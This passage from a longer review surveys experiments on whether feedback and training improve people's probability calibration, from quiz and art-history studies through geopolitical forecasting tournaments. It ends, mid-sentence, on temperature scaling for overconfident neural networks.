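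So people may be overconfident partly because they don't look for evidence against their answers. In the finer accounting, this is an extraction loss, which changing the scale can't repair. But listing reasons has not reliably helped. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) cites a forecasting experiment in which it did not help, along with an unknown number of unpublished failures. Perceptronics reports another failure, from the same research group.

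### Comparing kinds of feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave their participants several kinds of detailed feedback together. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, tested different kinds separately. Participants forecast 55 college football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. One group learned only the outcomes. A second group received calibration feedback, a third received resolution feedback, and a fourth received covariance feedback, which divides the Brier score differently, into average bias, the difference in confidence between right and wrong forecasts, and variation in confidence unrelated to being right.

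| Feedback | Effect on forecasts | Effect on use of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | Very little | None |
| Calibration | Better calibration, less over-forecasting | Rounder numbers, and fewer of them |
| Resolution | Much like outcomes only | Rounder numbers, and fewer of them |
| Covariance | Much like outcomes only | Rounder numbers |

Only calibration feedback did much good, and the improvement was in calibration. Resolution feedback failed because a forecaster who learns that her confidence barely separates right from wrong forecasts still doesn't know which games are more predictable. She needs information about football to learn that. Stone and Opel later trained discrimination separately for a similar reason.

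As in the earlier training, the improvement came in a single step, this time between the second and third sessions. The first round of calibration feedback apparently did little, possibly because it rested on only 55 forecasts. With so few, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated person a reliability score of 0.015 or more, as much as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants had before training, so the calibration graph shows mostly noise. Perceptronics warns that calibration curves from small samples can give unreliable feedback to people trying to improve.

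The results in *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (Önkal and Muradoğlu, 1995) at first seem to contradict the poor result for outcome feedback. For four weeks, 68 business students forecast the weekly price change of each of 34 Istanbul stocks by assigning probabilities to six ranges. One group saw only the new prices. A second saw the outcomes marked beside its own forecasts, and a third also received its scores and calibration results. Median calibration improved in all three groups. The table also includes a hypothetical forecaster who gives each range the same probability every week. The overall score is a Brier score summed over the six ranges, and lower is better in every column.

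| | Calibration, week 1 | Calibration, week 4 | Overall score, week 1 | Overall score, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prices only | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Outcomes beside forecasts | 0.088 | 0.030 | 0.914 | 0.891 |
| Scores and calibration results | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.887 | 0.818 |
| Equal probabilities every week | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

The hypothetical forecaster's calibration score improved by 0.022 without any learning, because prices in the fourth week happened to be spread more evenly over the six ranges. The group that saw only prices improved by 0.026. This change in prices may account for most of that improvement, but there was no group without feedback to test this. The other two groups improved by about twice as much. Only the students who received scores and calibration results ended up with a better overall score than they would have earned by assigning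 equal probabilities. They also became somewhat better at giving higher probabilities to the price changes that occurred.

### Outcomes alone: a smaller bias and more noise

Two experiments published in 2022 included a group without feedback. Participants saw ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country, forecast the next year's figure, and stated the probability that their forecast would be within 20% of the true figure. In the first experiment, 46 people learned the true figure after each of their first ten forecasts, while 41 did not. Both groups then forecast inflation in ten more countries without feedback.

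People expected too much inflation, and feedback reduced this bias from 0.38 percentage points to 0.22. But forecasts in the feedback group also varied more erratically from country to country, with an average random error of 0.78 points, against 0.68 in the other group. The two effects cancelled, and the average absolute error was 0.88 points in both groups. Perhaps seeing how much inflation varies encouraged people to put similar variation into their forecasts.

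The extra noise was in the inflation forecasts, but confidence followed a different pattern. Without feedback, overconfidence rose from 29 points in the first ten forecasts to 38 in the next ten. With feedback, it stayed at 24. Experience seems to have made people more confident unless they saw outcomes, so feedback mainly kept overconfidence from growing rather than reducing it. Averaged over both halves, the Brier score for stated confidence was 0.29 with feedback and 0.35 without. The smaller average bias would account for nearly all of that difference (0.33² − 0.24² is about 0.05). Even so, the feedback group did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

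Feedback lowered overconfidence by about the same amount on easy and hard countries. In terms of the cutoff model, people got a better idea of how often their forecasts succeed overall, but got no better at telling which ones would succeed.

The second experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, varied how often participants received feedback. Feedback after every fifth forecast reduced the bias in the inflation forecasts as much as feedback after every forecast. As in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training, people seem to have taken a simple lesson from the first few results and then stopped learning.

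Outcome feedback sometimes improves resolution. Baranski and Petrusic found this for difficult perceptual comparisons when people were told after each trial whether they were right. People who have just compared two stimuli may be able to connect the result with how the comparison felt. They can learn less from feedback on a quiz question about ancient Rome, because the next question will be about something else.

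### When calibration feedback fails

Sieck and Arkes asked 114 students to play attorneys judging prospective jurors. For each juror, the students saw five facts, such as age and church attendance, and predicted whether the person supported the right of terminally ill patients to end their own lives. The jurors were real survey respondents. Half of the students learned the true answer after each of 120 judgments, and everyone then judged another 60 jurors without feedback.

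The feedback made almost no difference. Among students who had no further help, those who had received feedback were 75% confident and 62% accurate on the final test, compared with 76% and 61% for those who had not.

Other students could look up a statistical equation's prediction, which was right on 74% of new cases. They did so for fewer than half of the jurors and were right on only 65%. Sieck and Arkes suspected that students neglected the equation because they overrated their own judgment. To test this, they had to lower the students' confidence, which proved difficult. Calibration feedback also failed to reduce overconfidence in a second experiment, with paid participants. Overconfidence fell only in a third experiment, which used an enhanced form of calibration feedback. Participants then relied more on the equation, and their judgments improved.

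That last result suggests that calibration training may do more than repair the scale. A doctor who learns that she is right less often than she thought may order another test, which can improve her accuracy even though the feedback contained no medical information. This works only if better evidence is available, as the equation was here.

The largest test of the simpler kinds of feedback also found no improvement in calibration. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) ran experiments with 610 and 871 people, who chose the more populous of two urban areas and stated their confidence. An outcome group learned after each question whether they were right, and after each block what percentage they had got right. A performance group also received a score for each answer and, after each block, a measure of their overall over-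 or underconfidence. The score came from the Practical scoring rule, a version of the logarithmic score (based on the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer) designed to be easier to understand. Neither group's calibration improved. People more open to evidence against their own views were better calibrated, but they did not improve any more than others.

Short training can improve calibration, though. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* describes a tournament in which 153 business students made 52 college football forecasts over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the app's training, which took less than 30 minutes, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. The training was generic rather than about football, so the benefit carried over to a new subject. The study was exploratory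 and small compared with the geopolitical forecasting tournaments that have also tested training. Its analysis matched trained students with similar others, which is weaker evidence than a large randomized comparison.

### Why the record is mixed

One explanation is that a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a stated probability was right. If someone says 90% and is wrong, the forecast may still have been a good one. It takes about 33 answers given at 90% to distinguish a true rate of 75% from one of 90% with reasonable confidence. A person who spreads answers evenly over six levels would need about 200 questions, the length of one of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's sessions. A person who made only 55 forecasts would have about nine at each level.

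This helps explain why people don't correct the shape of their scale from a few dozen outcomes, but not why they remain overconfident on average, which is much easier to detect. Sieck and Arkes's students saw 120 outcomes. Over that many judgments, chance typically moves accuracy by four or five percentage points. The students were overconfident by about three times that much, so any who kept a tally would have noticed.

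Feedback from single outcomes is also sound in principle. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that an assessor with coherent beliefs who learns the outcome of every earlier event always expects to be calibrated. Without outcomes, the assessor can expect this only if he or she considers the events independent, since otherwise one mistaken assumption could spoil many answers at once. The theorem describes what the assessor expects and doesn't guarantee success, but it does place the difficulty in how people use outcomes.

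Perhaps people fail because they have to add up the outcomes themselves. Benson and Önkal's results fit this explanation, since calibration feedback adds them up for people and was the only kind of feedback that helped. Martin and Mandel's results do not fit it, because their performance group was told its average over- or underconfidence and still did not improve.

One result in Sieck and Arkes's first experiment suggests a different failure. After the final test, students who had been able to consult the equation estimated how often they had been right. For cases where they thought they had disagreed with the equation, those without feedback estimated 61% and those with feedback 49%. Yet average confidence in individual judgments was nearly the same, at 76% with feedback and 77% without. The students who received feedback had apparently kept at least a rough tally of the outcomes but did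 not use it when they judged the next juror. As with the participants in Gigerenzer's experiments, this looks like a reporting loss.

Another proposal is that outcome feedback works when the questions are related and fails when they are not. Several older experiments fit this, including one in which feedback removed overconfidence when Swedish participants compared causes of death but had no effect on confidence in answers to assorted quiz questions. The newer experiments in which feedback failed fit poorly because their questions were related. Martin and Mandel's were all about urban populations, and Sieck and Arkes's were all about the same five facts.

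The number of training sessions can't be decisive, since Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants made nearly all their improvement in the first one. That session was long enough to produce a readable calibration graph, and participants received extensive individual feedback. Coaching may be what makes people apply their results to the next question. Sieck and Arkes's enhanced feedback succeeded after the plain version had failed, which is consistent with this explanation. But the experiments that worked and those that failed also differ in subject matter, participants and amount of practice. A cleaner test would give everyone the same 200 questions and the same kind of calibration graph, but have someone go through the graph with only half of them.

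## An experiment that trained calibration and discrimination separately

Benson and Önkal used calibration graphs to change how people used the probability scale, but they didn't teach any participants about football for comparison. Stone and Opel compared calibration feedback with lessons in the subject, using art history for both. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 psychology students with no art history training, trained them for up to 45 minutes, and then showed them 100 more. For each slide, the students saw the names of two periods, such as Medieval and Renaissance, and stated the probability that the work came from the later one.

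Half of the slides in each test were hard and half were easy. Stone and Opel had sorted them beforehand by testing 50 other students, who got 60% of the hard slides and 80% of the easy ones right.

The 29 students in the performance-feedback group each received a calibration graph of their first 100 answers. An experimenter spent two to five minutes explaining it and especially stressed avoiding extreme probabilities. The 30 students in the environmental-feedback group heard a 30-minute lecture on how to recognize the four periods used in the test. The other 25 students did an unrelated task. The two trained groups could consult their graphs or lecture notes during the second test.

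Each cell of the table gives the figure before and after training. An overconfidence of 0.188 is 18.8 percentage points.

| | Calibration graph | Lecture | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides: overconfidence | 0.188 → 0.106 | 0.176 → 0.184 | 0.188 → 0.168 |
| Hard slides: reliability | 0.095 → 0.067 | 0.094 → 0.090 | 0.094 → 0.093 |
| Hard slides: resolution | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
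| Hard slides: accuracy | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Easy slides: overconfidence | 0.042 → −0.022 | 0.041 → 0.112 | 0.049 → 0.023 |
| Easy slides: resolution | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |
| Easy slides: accuracy | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |

On the hard slides, the calibration graph reduced overconfidence but didn't improve discrimination, while the lecture did the opposite. After training, the graph group gave mostly probabilities between 30% and 70%. The other two groups used 0% and 100% more than any other answer, and those answers were generally the worst calibrated. The graph group had repaired its mapping by following simple advice. The lecture group gave even more extreme answers than the untrained group, but these were right about as often as other people's, so the lecture group must have learned some art history.

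The evidence for the lecture's effect on hard slides is strong (p < 0.001 against the untrained group), but the evidence for the graph is weaker. With the graph, overconfidence on hard slides fell six points more than in the untrained group, which was only just significant (p = 0.05). The difference in reliability was not quite significant (p = 0.07), and the difference in overconfidence on easy slides was not significant (p = 0.21).

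With only 50 slides, chance affects resolution as well as reliability. A person who guessed blindly but used all eleven possible answers would have an expected resolution of about 0.05, so the graph group's resolution may have dropped slightly only because its members used fewer different answers.

The students were novices, and the experiment took one two-hour session. Stone and Opel did not test whether either benefit lasted or carried over to another subject. They recommend giving people both kinds of feedback, but no group in the experiment received both.

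### Did the slides just become easier?

Teaching people a subject makes questions about it easier for them, so the hard–easy effect predicts less overconfidence even if they have not become better at using probabilities. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff faced this problem in a handwriting experiment published in 1977. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes the procedure. Two groups studied ten handwriting samples and then judged whether a European or an American had written each of ten others. Only one group's study samples were labeled with the writer's origin.

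The group with labels got 71% right and was much better calibrated than the group without them, which got 51% right. But anyone who always stated 70% confidence, like model B, would look well calibrated at 71% accuracy and badly overconfident at 51%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore attributed the improvement to the hard–easy effect.

Stone and Opel could separate these explanations because they tested two levels of difficulty. If the lecture only made the slides easier, overconfidence should have fallen on the hard slides, and the students should have become underconfident on the easy ones, where they had started out nearly calibrated. A real gain in calibration would have helped on the hard slides without doing harm on the easy ones. Overconfidence did not fall on either set, so the lecture did not improve calibration. Overconfidence did fall in the graph group, but easier questions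 can't explain why, because accuracy rose by only two points on each set, no more than in the untrained group.

The lecture raised average confidence (accuracy plus overconfidence) by almost the same amount on both sets of slides, from 75% to 90% on the hard ones and from 78% to 92% on the easy ones. Accuracy rose by 14 points on the hard slides but by only seven on the easy ones. Overconfidence on the hard slides stayed the same only because confidence and accuracy happened to rise by similar amounts.

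The graph also lowered confidence by similar amounts on the two sets, six points on the hard slides and four on the easy ones. On Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's measure of sensitivity to difficulty, where an ideal judge scores 1, no group reached 0.3 before or after training. After both kinds of training, people were still almost equally confident on slides of very different difficulty.

Stone and Opel suspect that the lecture made students too confident because it presented the features of each period as firm rules. The students knew they had learned something but had no way to judge how much. In the handwriting experiment, people had to work out their own rules from the samples and probably expected less of themselves. Stone and Opel also cite a 1965 experiment by Oskamp in which clinical psychologists and students grew more confident in their answers about a man as they read more about him,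 but barely more accurate.

An earlier experiment, by Oskamp in 1962, trained accuracy and calibration separately. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that accuracy training raised students' accuracy at judging personality-test profiles from 67% to 73% while their confidence stayed at 78%, so their overconfidence fell by six points. Calibration training lowered another group's confidence from 78% to 74% and left its accuracy at 68%, so its overconfidence fell by four points. The effect of accuracy training on overconfidence evidently depends on how much it raises confidence as well as accuracy.

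### Why the students judged "the later period"

Stone and Opel asked students for the probability of an event that didn't depend on the student's choice, instead of the usual probability of being right, because the two formats give different values for resolution. Suppose a perfectly calibrated doctor gives a 75% chance of a boy for half of all births and a 25% chance for the other half. The resolution of these forecasts is 0.0625. If the doctor instead names the likelier sex and states the probability of being right, the answer is 75% every time and resolution is zero. The doctor knows just as much, but that knowledge now lowers the uncertainty term from 0.25 to 0.1875 instead of raising resolution.

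Defining the event as "the later period" kept the uncertainty term the same even when the lecture raised accuracy, so the groups' resolution could be compared.

This choice matters because a student who learns more art history will have better resolution for "the later period" even without getting better at recognizing which answers are wrong. If the two periods are equally common and a student always states the same confidence, resolution equals (accuracy − 0.5)². Going from 57% to 71% right raises it from about 0.005 to 0.045, an increase as large as the 0.038 that Stone and Opel observed. The lecture clearly taught students to tell the periods apart, but it may not have improved their sense of when they were wrong, which is what resolution measures when people or language models state confidence in their own answers.

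### Feedback after every answer

The graph group saw only a summary of its results, whereas Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, studied feedback on single answers. Twenty students each made 384 comparisons, judging which of two lines was nearer to or farther from a central mark. After each comparison they stated how confident they were in their answer, and half of the students then learned whether it was right.

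| | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 75% | 3.5 points | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| Feedback after each trial | 74% | 9.7 points | 0.023 | 0.013 |

The difference between the groups was statistically significant for resolution but not for reliability. Calibration graphs have nearly the opposite effect. Because resolution here refers to the person's own answers, and accuracy was the same in both groups, better knowledge of the subject can't explain the difference in resolution. Baranski and Petrusic found that people without feedback often gave needlessly low confidence on the easier comparisons. Most of the gain came on those comparisons, while resolution on the hardest ones stayed close to zero. Feedback may therefore have helped people report a difference they could already sense.

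Later experiments don't support this result well. Petrusic and Baranski (1997) found in *Context, Feedback, and the Calibration and Resolution of Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* that feedback improved calibration when most comparisons were hard and worsened it when most were easy. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two experiments with 518 people in all, about half of whom received feedback after each trial. Feedback improved calibration, but even after seven days of training it had not improved perception or the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

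The larger sample deserves more weight. The results may also conflict less than they seem to. The newer experiments used a measure of sensitivity designed to be independent of how people use the confidence scale, whereas resolution can rise just because people place their cutoffs better.

*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) poses a more serious challenge to the separation of the two abilities. Over eight sessions, 29 people received points after every 27 perceptual judgments, based on the Brier score of their confidence ratings. A control group of 32 received points for perceptual performance. The group scored on confidence became more confident on average in the first session, then improved more slowly at telling their right answers from their wrong ones over the following sessions. Their overall improvement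 in Brier score carried over to a memory task. This suggests that feedback on confidence can first correct how people use the confidence scale and then improve discrimination.

But the scoring treated the lowest of the four ratings, "very low confidence", as a 0% chance of being right, although a guess between two options is right half the time. The early rise in confidence may have come partly from people learning this scale. Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, ran a preregistered replication with instructions that matched the scoring and rewards in every session. They found moderate evidence that the training had no effect, so the gain in discrimination looks doubtful.

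### When single outcomes teach the subject

Each label in the handwriting study gave the outcome for one case, and ten labels were enough to raise accuracy by 20 points, so subjects can learn quickly from outcomes.

For this to work, the same cues must recur from case to case, and it helps to see the answer while the case is still fresh in mind. The cues must also be strong enough. If a cue is right 90% of the time, about six cases are enough to distinguish it from a useless one at two standard errors. If it is right only 60% of the time, about 100 cases are needed, and more if several weak cues must be weighed together. This may be why Sieck and Arkes's students learned so little about their jurors.

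Feedback also can't improve accuracy unless there is something left to learn. In the line comparisons, the cues recurred and people were given the right answer immediately, but their accuracy did not improve. If noise in a person's vision limits their accuracy, knowing the right answer to one comparison does little to help them judge the next.

Outcome feedback can also change people's general confidence without teaching them anything about the subject. Stone and Opel describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which people learned the answers to five questions that looked easy but were hard. On the next 30 questions, they were slightly underconfident, while people without feedback were overconfident. In another experiment, by Stankov and Crawford, feedback on a vocabulary test increased overconfidence, presumably because people thought they were doing well. *The effect of performance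 feedback on metacognitive processes* reports that confidence was higher after positive than after negative feedback, whether or not the feedback was true.

Medical images seem well suited to learning from outcomes because signs of disease recur. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023) describes an experiment in which 125 Dutch interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays and then another ten without feedback. Confidence accounted for 5% of the variation in accuracy among interns who had received no feedback, 12% among those told whether they were right, and 19% among those who also received an explanation. Accuracy improved too, so it's unclear from this experiment whether the interns had become better judges of their own answers or just better at reading X-rays.

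A study of 69 medical residents, *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, found no overall effect of feedback on calibration. In an exploratory analysis, residents who received feedback were more underconfident than the others about their correct diagnoses, but just as overconfident about their wrong ones.

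## Training in geopolitical forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project tested probability training for four years, from 2011 to 2015, whereas Stone and Opel's experiment took two hours. Thousands of volunteers forecast real political and economic events. The project was one of five university-based groups in a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies.

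A typical question asked whether the European Union would make Serbia a candidate for membership by the end of 2011. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report that questions stayed open for 102 days on average in the first two years. Forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed, and the project then gave them a Brier score. They could see their own average score and a leaderboard of the best forecasters. The project paid them for taking part, regardless of accuracy. It randomly assigned them to work alone or in online teams, with or without a short course in probability.

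### A course of less than an hour

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the course, which changed somewhat from year to year. It taught forecasters to start from a comparison class (a set of similar past situations) and ask how often the event had happened in them. It also taught them to average independent estimates, use statistical models where these exist, revise forecasts in proportion to the strength of new evidence, and watch for biases such as overconfidence. In the third year, the course added advice about politics, such as finding out who holds power and what they want. A second course, given to other forecasters in the first year, taught them to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases.

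The table shows average scores for people working alone, on Brier's original, doubled scale.

| | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, probability course | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Year 1, scenario course | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| Year 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Year 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Year 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The improvement from training was statistically significant every year. It lasted for months after the lesson and carried over to subjects as different as bond yields and the Syrian civil war, whereas the improvement from Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training with quiz questions carried over only modestly.

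Dropout could have exaggerated the gain from training. Chang and colleagues analyzed only people who had answered more than 30 questions. In the first year, that left 152 untrained people but 119 and 113 from the two courses, although the groups had averaged 177 at the start. The trained people who remained may have been the more motivated ones. But Mellers and colleagues included nearly everyone in their analysis of the first year and still found a clear effect, so dropout can't explain the whole gain.

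In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which pieces of advice they had used for each forecast. Only the use of comparison classes was correlated with significantly better scores. The political advice made no measurable difference. The correlation may not be causal, since comparison classes may be easiest to find for events that are easy to predict.

Chang and colleagues measured practice by how many forecasts a person made per question. People who made more had better scores in all four years, even after accounting for training and cognitive ability, though the association was weaker in the last two. Trained people also tended to update more often, which could explain roughly a fifth of the course's effect in the first and third years. But people who update a forecast have seen later news, so the association between practice and scores doesn't show that practice improved anyone's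 judgment. Later forecasts also don't fully explain the course's benefit, because in the first year, trained people working alone had better scores than untrained people in the week a question opened (0.40 against 0.44).

The size of the training effect is still disputed because forecasters chose which questions to answer and when. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the first two years in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, using a model that separates forecasting ability from these choices, and found that the effects of training and teams shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. Mellers replies in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that choosing questions and timing well is part of a forecaster's skill, and proposes a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period.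 The reply is reasonable if the aim is to win a tournament, but it helps less in determining whether training made people better at turning what they knew into probabilities.

### Calibration and experience

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) studied 2,860 forecasters and 344 questions from the competition's first three years. It measured confidence as the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome they considered most likely. Average confidence was 65.4%, and 63.3% of these predictions came true. Miscalibration was worst at the top of the scale, where only 84% of the predictions made with 100% confidence came true.

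| | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training mainly lowered forecasters' confidence, while working in teams mainly raised their accuracy. Training had a statistically significant effect on overconfidence among people working alone, but not among those in teams. Moore and colleagues excluded the "superforecasters", the top 2% of each year's forecasters, whom the project placed together in elite teams the following year. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters had better calibration and resolution than trained forecasters in ordinary teams.

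Lower overconfidence explains little of the improvement in Brier scores. If overconfidence were the same at every level of confidence, reducing it from 4.3 points to 2.0 would lower the Brier score by about 0.0014. On the same scale, the course lowered the score by about 0.018 on average over those three years. Even replacing every forecast of 100% with 84% would lower the score by only another 0.002.

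The course must therefore have improved discrimination, and Mellers and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Training improved both parts of the Brier score in both years they studied, but the evidence was much stronger for resolution (p < 0.001) than for reliability (p of about 0.04). This is puzzling because the hour-long course taught probability and nothing about countries such as Serbia, and in Stone and Opel's experiment only the art lecture improved discrimination.

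### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, offer an explanation. They divide a forecaster's skill into bias, information and noise, and illustrate these with a game. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters state the probability of two heads. A forecaster with no information should always say 25%. A forecaster who learns the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The second forecaster's answers vary, but all of the variation reflects real information.

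A biased forecaster might believe that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and so say 60% after seeing heads. A noisy forecaster sees the first toss and also an unrelated toss, mistakes the pair for the two that count, and says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The scores follow from the set-up:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information, always says 25% | 0.188 | 0 | 0 |
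| Sees the first toss | 0.125 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Sees the first toss, biased | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.063 |
| Sees the first toss, noisy | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.021 |

Replacing 60% with 50% repairs the bias completely, so the bias is purely a mapping fault. Noise does two kinds of damage, and recalibration repairs only one. It would change the noisy forecaster's 100% to 50% and 0% to 17%, which removes the reliability term but leaves a score of 0.167, still 0.042 above the ideal. That remainder is a reporting loss, because the forecaster saw the toss that mattered, but anyone who hears "0%" can't tell whether that toss or the irrelevant one came up tails. If the forecaster ignored the irrelevant toss, resolution would triple without any new knowledge.

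For real events, nobody can list the relevant tosses. The model instead assumes that each event depends on the sum of all relevant signals, Z*, and happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster's reading of the signals is another quantity, Z. Both have normal distributions, and Z* has a variance of 1. Then

bias = E[Z] − E[Z*]
information = Cov(Z, Z*)
noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*).

Information runs from 0 for a forecaster who knows nothing to 1 for one who knows everything. The forecaster reports Φ(Z / √(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This would be the correct probability if Z had no bias or noise.

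A single forecast can't reveal the three quantities, but forecasts of many events can. Bias makes the average forecast too high or too low for the base rate. Information makes forecasts higher for events that happen than for events that don't, and noise is the variation left over. The calculation depends on the assumption that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. A forecaster who knew about the noise would move each forecast toward the base rate, and would then look exactly like someone with no noise and less information, equal to

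information² / (information + noise).

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. The table shows how much each part lowered the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score. The effect of changing one part depends on the other two, so the researchers averaged each part's effect over every order in which the three could change.

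| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teams, untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teams, trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise. For people working alone, it cut noise from 0.91 to 0.70 and left information at 0.34. By the formula above, a reader could then recover 20% more information from their forecasts, although the forecasters knew no more than before. Teams and superforecasters also had less bias and more information, but lower noise was still the largest part of their advantage.

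The forecasts contained a lot of noise to remove. The questions asked about changes from the status quo, and about 19% of these changes happened. Always forecasting 19% would have scored about 0.15, where lower is better. A month before the outcome, untrained people working alone scored 0.21 and trained people working alone scored 0.19, so both groups would have done better by giving the base rate, had they known it. Trained teams scored about 0.14 and superforecasters 0.08.

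The model does not show where the noise arises. If a person reports "very likely" as 80% one day and 95% the next, the noise is a reporting loss. If irrelevant news sways their judgment before they think of a number, the noise is an extraction loss. Satopää and colleagues suspect that training helped people translate their judgments into numbers, for example by teaching them that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 while 90% means 9 to 1.

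Satopää and colleagues also count overconfidence as noise, because it makes forecasts vary too much. Some of the noise reduction may therefore be an ordinary mapping repair, as people followed the advice to avoid extremes. But rescaling alone would not have changed resolution, so the improvement in resolution suggests that training also made forecasts more consistent. In a follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, they found that averaging people's forecasts helps almost entirely by reducing noise. This is the expected result if the model measures noise correctly, because averaging cancels random errors.

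### Which comparisons isolate feedback

Everyone in the tournament learned the outcomes and received scores, so the difference between trained and untrained people measures the effect of the course. This comparison can't show how much the feedback contributed, or whether the course would have worked without it. The course also included a little feedback of its own, in a quiz where people stated their confidence and then learned how accurate they had been.

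The comparison between teams and individuals doesn't isolate feedback either, because team members shared news and criticized each other's reasoning. Superforecasters differed in even more ways, since they were chosen for their past accuracy, worked with other top performers, and made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row, so they had not simply been lucky. But nobody randomly assigned equally good forecasters to work without an elite team, so the effect of their ability can't be separated from the effect of the team.

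The comparison between returning forecasters and newcomers comes closest to testing the effect of feedback. In the second year, untrained veterans had already received a season of outcomes and scores, but Chang and colleagues report the same average score for them as for untrained newcomers, 0.39. The sample of 148 veterans and 46 newcomers was large enough to rule out a large benefit. On a scale adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the training course improved scores by 0.15 that year, while the extra season could plausibly have improved them by 0.07 at most. The third-year veterans did slightly worse than the newcomers, but some of those newcomers had come from rival research groups and probably had forecasting experience.

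Moore and colleagues also found no significant difference in calibration between people with one, two and three years of experience. They contradict themselves on whether calibration improved within a year. Even a clear improvement would be hard to interpret, because the mix of questions changed.

These comparisons are not randomized, since veterans chose to return and the project had moved the best of them to elite teams. Removing so few people should have changed the veterans' average only slightly, and people who return are probably more motivated than average, which makes the lack of improvement more striking. But newcomers also received feedback during the year. If people learn most of what they can from their first few results, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants did, comparing whole years would not reveal that learning.

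Forecasters are likely to learn slowly from this kind of feedback. The average forecaster answered 48 questions in the first year and 65 in the second, too few for a readable calibration graph, and a Brier score alone is a poor guide to what a forecaster is getting wrong.

The leaderboard may have discouraged honest forecasts. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance can report 0.5% and get a slightly better score 95% of the time. This worsens their expected score but may improve their chance of finishing first. Satopää and colleagues suspect this incentive is why superforecasters' probabilities became too low in the last days before some questions closed.

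## Correcting a classifier's probabilities without retraining it

Feedback can change both how people use the probability scale and how well they judge the cases. With a machine classifier, an engineer can separate the two by correcting the probabilities without retraining the classifier, using outcomes from cases outside the training data.

### One number for an overconfident network

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that this was no longer true. They compared an old five-layer network, LeNet, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

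Training probably causes these networks' overconfidence. It lowers the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right category. A large network eventually gets almost every training image right, and can then lower its loss further by pushing its probabilities toward 100%. That confidence is justified on the training images but not on new ones. In one run, the log loss on test images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The outcome feedback itself produced the fault, because it came from images the network had already learned.

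Guo and colleagues repaired the fault with the same loss but with outcomes from held-out images. For each image, the network computes a score z_k for every category k, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the logits by a single number, T:

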